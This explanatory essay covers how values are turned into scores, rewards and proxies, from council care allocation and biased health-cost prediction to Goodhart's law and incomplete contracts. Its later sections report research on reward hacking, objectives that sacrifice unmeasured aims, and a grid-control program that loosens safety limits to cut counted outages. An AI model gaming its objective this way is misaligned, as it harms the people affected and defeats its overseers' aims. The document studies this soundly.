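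Adding up weighted scores can also make it impossible to put a Pareto optimal applicant first. Suppose a fourth applicant, W, scores 5, 6 and 4.5. Only Z matches or beats W on every count, so if Z withdraws, W is Pareto optimal. Even then, no set of weights can put W first. A blend of 30 per cent of X's scores and 70 per cent of Y's comes to 5.5, 6.2 and 4.7, which is higher than W on all three counts, so at least one of X and Y always has a higher total than W. A council might still want to put W first because W is in real difficulty on all three counts. It could do so by ranking people on their lowest score, which is 4.5 for W, 4 for Y and 2 for X. This method also gives each person a single number, so the limitation comes from using weighted sums, not from using single numbers in general.

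With one place and three applicants, the council has to choose even if the applicants' claims are incommensurable. This is the strongest practical reply to Chang, and it is correct, but having to choose does not show that the chosen applicant had a better claim than the others. The council could equally well draw lots, or adopt a rule and publish it.

Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues dealt with this problem in allocating livers for transplant. They used historical American records to simulate hundreds of possible allocation policies. One ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Each policy produces a single ranking whenever a liver arrives, so surgeons don't have to weigh distance against urgency for each patient. The researchers compared the policies on total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance,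 and identified those that another policy beat on all three measures. They left policymakers to make the trade-off by choosing among the rest.

### Rewards in machine learning

The day-centre example involves one decision, but councils review care packages repeatedly, and each decision affects the next. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make such sequences of decisions by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what researchers call the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of such a reward.

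Most work in the field uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, and the task is to take each action exactly once. Suppose a carer visits Mrs Pryce on Monday and Thursday and can either help with a bath or do some shopping. Mrs Pryce wants one of each and doesn't mind the order. Let $m_b$ and $m_s$ be the rewards for bathing and shopping on Monday, and $t_b$ and $t_s$ the rewards on Thursday. Both good plans must then have a higher total than both bad ones. But

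$$\underbrace{(m_b + t_s)}_{\text{good}} + \underbrace{(m_s + t_b)}_{\text{good}} = \underbrace{(m_b + t_b)}_{\text{bad}} + \underbrace{(m_s + t_s)}_{\text{bad}}$$

The two good plans always have the same combined score as the two bad plans, so the good plans cannot both score higher than both bad plans.

This limit is easy to remedy. If Thursday's record includes what the carer did on Monday, the programmer can reward whichever job is still to be done. The aims in this example can be put on one scale. The reward failed because the system's description of the situation left out what the carer had already done.

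Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small simulated environments and found that, in nearly all their settings, rewards could express only some of them. They wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. But someone must first specify which ways of behaving are acceptable, and a poorly specified problem lacks that specification. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) illustrates the same difficulty with a trivial case, in which anyone who already knows the right action in every situation can write a reward that gives 1 for that action and −1 for any other.

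Rewards also have trouble expressing a preference for drawing lots. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. Likewise, a council that wanted a fair lottery between X and Y could give both the same reward, but a program that always chose X would then score as well as one that tossed a coin.

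### The exact conditions for a single reward

Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for each event can be the utility it adds. But that amount may depend on everything that happened before.

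For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that putting an event $t$ in front of a history $h$ always has this effect:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The event can add a fixed amount and make everything after it matter less, but it cannot reverse the order of two possible futures. Mrs Pryce's preferences about baths break this rule, because a bath on Monday makes shopping the better choice on Thursday, and shopping on Monday makes a bath the better choice. Bowling and colleagues proved that, given their reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

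Firm limits can break the axioms too. Suppose a council wants its clients to have as much company as possible, provided that the average risk of a serious fall stays below 10 per cent a year. Plan A has a risk of 8 per cent and offers little company, while plan B has a risk of 12 per cent and offers a lot. The council prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether plan C, which has a risk of 4 per cent, replaces the chosen plan. The average risk becomes 6 per cent with A and 8 per cent with B. Both are within the limit, so the council now prefers B for the company. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Yet many public bodies work under limits on averages, and an engineer can program the limit directly as a constraint instead of including it in the reward.

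Completeness is the harder axiom to do without. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that don't allow incommensurable options.

### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues, including Sutton (2021), went further and proposed that maximizing reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. They wrote that a single number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives, and regarded methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases.

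Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They pointed out that weighted sums cannot select some good compromises, as with applicant W. They also argued that no single number can represent a strict priority, such as "safety first, and isolation only to break ties". This is true if scores are continuous, but with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a council could multiply safety by 100 and add isolation, giving X 902, Z 606 and Y 408.

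Their more useful argument for a council is that a system can adapt at once when a new administration changes the weights, provided it has learned about safety, isolation and carer strain separately. If it has only received the combined total, it cannot recover how much each one contributed.

Bowling and colleagues show that the two sides disagree about whether every sensible goal satisfies the axioms. Separate rewards can express goals that a single reward cannot, but only goals that violate at least one axiom. Someone who thinks every sensible goal satisfies the axioms will therefore see no advantage in separate rewards. If Chang is right about completeness, some sensible goals do violate the axioms, and the extra flexibility is worth having.

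### Agents that cannot recognise a hard choice

Wang argues that current AI agents built as optimizers cannot distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. An agent that maximizes a weighted total always finds a winner or a tie. An agent that lists Pareto-optimal options would list X and Y whether their claims were equal, incommensurable or clearly different in strength.

The distinction matters in practice. Suppose a council treats Mrs Pryce's plans A+ and B as tied and switches her from A+ to B in spring because B is easier to staff. In autumn it treats B and A as tied and switches her to A. Each change looks harmless, but she ends up with a plan that everyone agrees is worse than the one she started with.

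Wang's tentative solution is to give an agent several sets of weights and let it act only when they all favour the same option. With the two unequal sets in the table, X beats Y by 6.6 to 5.0 under one, and Y beats X by 6.6 to 3.8 under the other, so the agent reports a hard choice. Suppose a second visit shows that X is lonelier than the assessor thought, and X's isolation score rises from 2 to 3. X's totals become 6.8 and 4.4. X's claim is now stronger under both sets, but they still rank X and Y differently, as in the small-improvement argument. Wang has not tested the idea on a working system and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single set of weights. That would be a drawback for a self-driving car but would matter little to a council that takes weeks over an application.

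Better data on human preferences would not necessarily help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that when people compare options to help developers align AI systems, they generally have to pick a winner and cannot answer "neither". Wang doubts that adding this answer would be enough, because few people can reliably tell incommensurable options from equal ones, or from options they are unsure about.

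Language models are a special case because nobody writes a set of weights for them to apply to different values when they answer a question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that no single utility function, even with random noise added, could explain the inconsistent choices of seven models, and that a mixture of several rankings predicted them better. This looks like Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury, but confusion can also produce several rankings, and nobody has shown that the models' rankings correspond to defensible ways of weighing values.

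An agent that recognised a hard choice would still have to make it. Chang thinks people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option, which partly decides what sort of person they will be. Kozlovski concludes that people who hand these choices to a machine give up some control over who they are. This is a good reason to let Mrs Pryce choose between her flat and sheltered housing. It is a much weaker argument in the case of the day-centre place, because an official would be choosing between X and Y, and neither of them would be shaping her own life.

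### Who sets the weights

Most of the mathematical obstacles have mathematical remedies, such as a fuller record, a constraint or a formula other than a weighted sum. A council with a finite list of applicants can always give each one a number, such as their place in the queue. The small-improvement argument shows only that one number per option cannot faithfully represent incomplete preferences. A set of rankings can represent them, but somebody has to decide which rankings to include, and two officials who disagree about whether 0.6 is a reasonable weight for safety will disagree about that too.

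Wang gives a reason to doubt that more discussion could end all such disputes. A panel of experts could agree on every value and every fact, and also agree that no exact set of weights is the right one. The council would then have no error to correct and no dispute to settle, but it would still have to choose the weights and answer for them to X, Y and Z.

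## How a purpose becomes a variable to predict

Suppose the council has settled its weights and accepts responsibility for them. It still can't train a model to predict need, because its database has no column for need. Somebody has to choose an existing column and decide how it will represent need. Computer scientists call this work problem formulation. People narrow an institution's purpose to a construct, find a recorded quantity to represent that construct, turn the quantity into a label (the answer the model should learn to give for each past case), and set a threshold at which a prediction leads to action.

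### Selling leads to car dealers

Passi and Barocas watched a company go through these steps. In 2017, one of them worked for six months on the data science team of a large American firm, which they refer to by a pseudonym. A subsidiary, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

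Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, and others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a lead was good for a dealer if that dealer would finance the person. The dealers' past decisions were the obvious label, but few dealers shared them. About a tenth of the leads came with an approximate credit score, so the business team asked the data scientists to predict scores for the rest. Suppliers used different but overlapping score ranges. The analysts got round part of this problem by relying on market research and trade wisdom that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chance of a loan.

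| Step | CarCorp's choice | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep dealers as customers by improving leads | Project manager |
| Construct | Whether a given dealer would finance the person | Business and data science teams |
| Recorded quantity | Credit score range | Business team, after the data scientists found too few dealer decisions |
| Label and threshold | Score above or below 500 | Business analysts |

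For people with scores near 500, the models were at best slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and the company halted the project. A business analyst blamed the problem itself, because he thought people had good credit for one reason and bad credit for a thousand, most of which nobody could record. He also thought a model could have distinguished a score of 750 from one of 450, but nearly all the people whose details CarCorp sold had low scores. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls the choice of whom to make predictions about the "prediction universe" and counts it as part of problem formulation.

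The change of label would have affected borrowers, because matching people to dealers gives almost everyone a chance with some dealer, while a cut-off at 500 drops everyone below it, including people whom some dealers would have financed. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. The staff did not discuss any of this and chose based on what data they had and what more data would cost.

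### Value judgements in the mathematics

Sometimes the main objection is to the purpose. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. In a calculation they quote, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would pay one poor student's full tuition and splits it into four discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each still pays $15,000 a year, so together they bring in $240,000 over four years. Even if the predictions are excellent, a university that wanted the most diverse class likely to graduate would need different ones.

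Other value judgements are harder to spot because they look like technical details. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) find such judgements in each part of an optimization problem. The decision variable is whatever the software is free to set, so it limits the options the software can compare. If the council's software can set only weekly hours of care, it cannot compare more hours with a grab rail or a ground-floor flat. The constraints are also somebody's choice. A programmer who enters last year's budget as a fixed limit rules out asking for more money.

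Even the measure of error is a choice, and Laufer and colleagues note that developers sometimes pick one because it is easy to compute with. Suppose five past applicants whose records matched Mrs Pryce's received 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 hours a week. A model that minimises the average gap between predicted and actual hours will predict 7, the middle value, because this measure counts an hour too few as being as bad as an hour too many. If the council thought an hour too few was three times as bad, the best prediction would be 9.

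Measurement introduces its own assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which counted a claimant's income over a rolling month. Someone whose employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Both payments were correct, but the calculation depended on the false assumption that any one-month window would contain one month's wages.

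### Checking a proxy

Jacobs and Wallach recommend that developers borrow the checks that social scientists use. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. It has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct it is supposed to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, summarises several components of their account of validity. Here is how the council could apply them to past hours of care as a proxy for need:

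- Content validity: hours should cover every relevant aspect of need. They cover washing and dressing, but not whether someone has company.
- Convergent validity: hours should agree with other measures of need, such as an occupational therapist's rating.
- Discriminant validity: hours should not vary with something else. If people in villages get fewer hours because agencies cannot find carers there, hours partly measure the supply of carers.
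- Predictive validity: hours should be related to things that need ought to predict, such as later admissions to hospital.
- Hypothesis validity: hours should fit what people already know about need, for example that it tends to rise after a stroke.

These checks are still needed when a model is highly accurate on held-out cases. A model that predicted recorded hours perfectly would reproduce the shortage of carers in villages. Passi and Barocas make the same point about arrests, which developers often use as a proxy for crime. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, the errors are in both the training data and the test data, so the test can't reveal them. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, has this problem, since its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

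### Predicting cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could measure the effects of a poor proxy because they had a system's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. American health systems use the software to choose people for "high-risk care management", which gives patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year.

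The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and the developers trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. This choice was reasonable because saving money was one of the programme's aims, sick people usually cost more, and insurers keep good records of what they pay. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by how well tools predicted costs when it compared ten of the most widely used ones.

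Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The model did not use race as an input, but at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

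The cost predictions themselves showed little bias. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, costs in the following year averaged \$35,541 for Black patients and \$34,059 for White patients. If $R$ is the score, $C$ the cost and $H$ the number of chronic conditions, then:

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}] \quad \text{but} \quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

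Both can be true because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

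A count of diagnoses is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

They then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring 3 per cent with the total-cost model and 26.7 per cent with the chronic-conditions model.

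PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* and Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* gave a larger figure, reporting that the Black share of selected patients should have been about 46 per cent instead of 18. Obermeyer and colleagues got this figure from a simulation, not from a retrained model. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill.

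The result also held beyond the one hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients. PBS reported that retraining the model on different data reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The hospital's doctors, who made many of the final decisions, had corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores.

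Whether the new label made the model less accurate depends on what the model was supposed to predict. The patients whom the total-cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, against 12.1 per cent for those whom the chronic-conditions model ranked highest. The drop is a real loss for an insurer trying to forecast its bills, but it isn't an error for a hospital looking for ill people. Cofone (2025) generalises from cases like this in a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, arguing that there can be no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy because accuracy is always relative to an output variable that somebody chose.

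### Describing a meal and judging it

Developers can also pay people to label examples. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the wording of the question affects the labels. They invented four simple sets of rules, covering clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. A school meal broke the rules if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

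One group of participants read the rule, looked at a photograph of a meal and decided whether it broke the rule. Another group never saw the rule and answered three yes-or-no questions about sugar, fried food and vegetables. The researchers counted any yes as a violation. Since the rule depended only on those three features, the two methods should have given the same results. For each rule, 20 people in each group labelled each of 2,000 photographs or comments.

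Participants who only described features produced more violations than those who judged violations directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For individual items, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals. Among meals that people found hard to classify, they differed significantly on 63 per cent. Missing context does not explain the gap, because another group described the features after being told, for example, that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", and its labels still differed from the direct judgements.

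Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of new items. The models that learned from descriptions were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they pass judgement because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, can harm someone. They did not test this explanation directly. Their participants were online workers applying made-up rules, and the researchers chose examples in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary use.

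In home care, giving someone the benefit of the doubt might mean saying "yes" more often, because a "yes" brings help instead of a penalty. An assessor might say that Mrs Pryce can just about wash herself, but also say "yes" when asked whether she should have help with washing. A model trained on the descriptions would then give her too little help. This is a guess, since the experiment covered only rules that people can break, but a council could test it cheaply by asking its own staff both questions.

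### When a better variable helps

Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain measurement error. If a person's true height is $h$, reading number $n$ is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings with a ruler gets closer and closer to $h$. The heights people give on dating websites do not work like this, because men exaggerate more often than women, and by more. Collecting more profiles would not remove the difference, but a tape measure would.

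Medical cost had the same defect as the dating profiles. Its errors differed systematically by race, so data from more patients would not have helped, but predicting a different variable did. The school-meal labels had a similar problem. If the school wants software to decide as its staff would, it should collect verdicts on the meals instead of descriptions of them.

For need of care, however, there may be no agreed $h$. Suppose one assessor thinks loneliness is as serious as the risk of a fall, and another thinks the council should first make sure that people are clean, dressed and safe. Even with perfect information about Mrs Pryce, they will recommend different hours. The council can average their answers, but the result describes the opinions of the assessors it asked, and a different group would give a different average. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct "essentially contested" when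 people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Their main example is fairness. They argue that people should debate such differences openly as differences about values, because the people a system affects find it harder to take part in a dispute about mathematics.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether people would still disagree if measurement were perfect, though most real cases involve both problems. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes a poverty programme in Jordan that, according to Human Rights Watch, rejects families who own a car less than five years old. Some poor families need a car to fetch water or get to work, so car ownership is a bad proxy for wealth, and asking what the car is for would improve it. Better questions still wouldn't settle how poor a family should have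 to be before the state helps.

In the hospital case, too, everyone could agree on one point, that a sicker patient should not rank below a healthier one merely because she had received less treatment. It is less obvious whether the programme should put the sickest patients first, prevent emergencies or save money. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that any of their three labels could be justified as a measure of a patient's likely benefit, although the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

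### Predicting who will benefit

Need can also differ from benefit. The hospital wanted to give extra nursing to the patients it would help most, and the health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. This assumption is often plausible, but it can be wrong. Suppose one applicant has a 60 per cent chance of a serious fall this year, which a daily visit would reduce to 55 per cent, and another has a 30 per cent chance, which a visit would reduce to 10 per cent. A model that predicts falls ranks the first applicant higher, although visiting the second would prevent four times as many falls on average.

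To rank people by benefit, the council would have to estimate

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X = x]$$

where $Y(0)$ is 1 if someone with recorded facts $x$ would fall without a visit and 0 if not, and $Y(1)$ is the same for a visit. Nobody can observe both for the same person in the same year. Old records are a poor guide, because assessors chose whom to help and may have had reasons that they did not write down. A council could get better estimates by giving visits at random to some of the applicants on a waiting list.

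*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by more than thirty researchers, argues that an institution changes its policy when it starts using predictions. It argues that people should judge this change by comparing its outcomes with those of what the institution would otherwise do, such as leaving the decision to staff or using fixed priority categories. Those alternatives also have unclear targets. The paper cites a study of American housing vouchers which found that the priority categories mixed local ties, health needs and old ideas about which poor people deserve help.

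Programmes that use predictions about students have had mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested that it had little or no effect. The Georgia trial tested the advice and the data together, so it cannot show how much the predictions contributed. But the contrast fits the view that a prediction helps only if somebody can act usefully on it.

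Choosing benefit as the target does not guarantee success either. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which some employment caseworkers received software that recommended the programme it estimated would help each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored the software.

People also disagree about whether benefit is the right target. Of the two applicants in the example, the one with a 60 per cent chance of falling is in twice as much danger, but a council that ranks by benefit would not visit her because she is harder to help. The council could use a trial to find out how many falls each policy would prevent, but not to decide whether it should put the person in greater danger first.

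## What optimization does to the aims left out

A proxy can describe past cases well and still mislead once software starts choosing actions to raise it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A program gives one of three answers, the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the program's score, which mixes quality with an irrelevant feature, is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the program's usual answers, the score correlates well with quality, at about 0.88. But a program that always gives the highest-scoring answer will give the third, which is the worst, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

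### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when officials use them for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

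- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. The applicants with the highest predicted need will include many whose need the model has overestimated.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary values of the proxy breaks down at extreme ones. Clients with three visits a day may do better than clients with one, but ten a day would leave Mrs Pryce no peace.
- Causal: raising the proxy does nothing for the aim, because something else linked the two. Members of a lunch club may go into hospital less often because only fairly fit people can get there, so enrolling frail people would not make them fit.
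- Adversarial: people with aims of their own respond to the proxy. A care agency that earns a fee per visit can split one long visit into four short ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody using an inexact measure can avoid the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can allow for them. The claims are compatible because a council can lower all its highest predictions by the right average amount without knowing which applicants the model overestimated.

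How much harm the errors do depends on how common very large ones are. Write the score as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $G$ is the applicant's true need and $\xi$ is the error. Suppose that both follow bell curves, that they are independent, and that need has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. From a formula that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, derive, the average need of people above a very high cut-off $m$ is then about $0.8m$. Raising the cut-off still finds needier people, although among those above it the score says less and less about who needs help most. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

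This changes if huge errors are rare but not negligible, as when a clerk occasionally types 70 hours instead of 7. The very highest scores may then come mostly from typing errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that with errors like these, pushing the measure further can become useless or even harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case in which large errors tend to go with low need. With one setting of their formula, doubling the cut-off reduces the average need of the people selected to a quarter of what it was. They point out that in practice nobody observes either the goal or the error, so a council could not simply look up which case it was in.

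### Twelve units of staff time

The software discussed so far only selects from what already exists. Software that reallocates resources can also damage aims that its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this as a world with $L$ attributes, all of which a person values. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so past some point none can rise unless another falls, and each has a lowest possible level. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and the machine maximizes it.

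If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level, because the machine could trade any remaining amount for a little more of an attribute that the objective includes.

Suppose the council has 12 units of staff time a week for Mrs Pryce, to divide between washing, safety and company. The true value of a plan is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, because the first unit of anything does more good than the tenth. The software's score adds only the square roots for washing and safety, because nobody records company. The last column shows the true value if logarithms replace the square roots.

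| Washing | Safety | Company | Software's score | True value (square roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | **6.00** | **4.16** |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 | 3.91 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | **4.90** | 4.90 | no lower limit |

The score rises with each row of the table. The true value also rises until the even split, then falls. An official who checked only the first three rows would correctly conclude that a higher score meant a better plan in those rows.

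With square roots, losing all company lowers Mrs Pryce's total by 1.1 out of 6, or about 18 per cent. With logarithms, the loss grows without limit as the time for company approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give exact conditions for this worse outcome. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns, as in the table, help to meet the first condition. Whether the second holds depends on Mrs Pryce's life. If company only means conversation, the square roots may be about right, but once her neighbour has moved, it may also mean somebody finding her after a fall.

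Choosing a different pair of aims does not necessarily help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a website that ranks posts and whose four aims are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's wellbeing. Optimizing hard enough for any two of these made the total across all four worse than at the start.

### Changing the objective along the way

One remedy in the paper is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective omits, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. But if company had to stay at 8, its value in the first row of the table, the software could only move time between washing and safety, which are already equal, and Mrs Pryce would never get the better plan. The designers would also need to know which omitted things to protect.

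Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let people replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the machine off. At each review, the person builds the objective from the attributes where a small increase would currently do the most good. In the first row, an extra unit of washing or safety is worth roughly twice as much as an extra unit of company, so the council's objective is right for now. When all three are at 4, an extra unit of each is worth the same, and the council should stop. By 5, 5 and 2, an extra unit of company is worth the most.

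They prove that this gives steady improvement if two further assumptions hold. The machine must lower one attribute only to raise another, so that nothing is wasted, and it must not move too far between reviews. Without the first assumption, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. They combine the two remedies to reach the best possible state. People repeatedly let the machine trade the most valuable attribute against the least valuable while it holds the rest fixed.

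Regular reviews require less of the council than a complete formula would, because officials need only judge which aims matter most at present. But reviews protect only the aims that the reviewers think to check, so somebody still has to visit Mrs Pryce and notice that she is lonely.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about machines far more capable than people. In their example, a program runs an electricity grid with an objective that rewards fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety limits that trigger them and makes a serious blackout more likely. Under their assumptions, a capable enough machine with a fixed objective about outcomes does worse than one acting at random, unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want.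 Limiting how hard the machine optimizes can make an imperfect objective useful, as stopping at the even split does in the table. Their main theorem unrealistically assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, though a second version lets outcomes within a group share a value. They also prove only that a suitable limit exists for some objective, not where a designer should set it.

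### Why contracts work despite their gaps

Economists studied omitted aims in contracts long before computer scientists encountered them in software. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for \$200 that does not cover hurricanes or rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting takes effort, and because some terms would be too hard to prove in court. People who write objectives for machines leave gaps for much the same reasons.

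Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot whose reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room with a worker whose contract pays her per box. If a vase turns up on the route, the robot knocks it over. The worker walks round it, although her contract doesn't cover vases. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for the damage, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and social norms fill the gaps in her contract, but the robot has no equivalent unless somebody builds one.

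Likewise, a carer whose contract covers only washing and dressing may ring Mrs Pryce's daughter if Mrs Pryce has not spoken to anyone else all week. Scheduling software with the objective in the table would remove the time the carer still has to keep her company.

Designers can't fill the gaps with a fixed list of norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that breaking a vase while moving boxes may not matter if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, but may matter a great deal if the patients consider the vase sacred. They conjecture that machines will need to predict what a community would condemn in a given situation. Comparing a machine to a worker is imperfect, because a worker has interests of her own, whereas a machine gets its goal from its designer. They reply that any difference between the written reward and what the designer wants creates the same kind of conflict as between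 a worker and an employer.

Contract theory also suggests optimizing less. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores, because scores are easy to measure and creative problem-solving is not. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI agents. If $w_i$ is the true weight of aim $i$ and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the weight were

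$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers aim } i \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than what the designers really want, drives the agent's behaviour. With $\lambda = 1$ and equal weights, the formula gives the 6, 6 and 0 in the last row of the table. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it gives about 5.3, 5.3 and 1.3, and the true value rises from 4.90 to 5.77. A carer's conscience also lowers $\lambda$. Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, any $\lambda$ above zero leaves the unmeasured aims with less than their best share, but the example shows that the loss in true value can be small.

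They also argue that evaluations will cover a shrinking share of what matters as agents get more tools, since 10 tools form 45 pairs that might interact and 20 tools form 190. They count the unchecked interactions but don't show how much each one matters.

### Gaming a score in 2026

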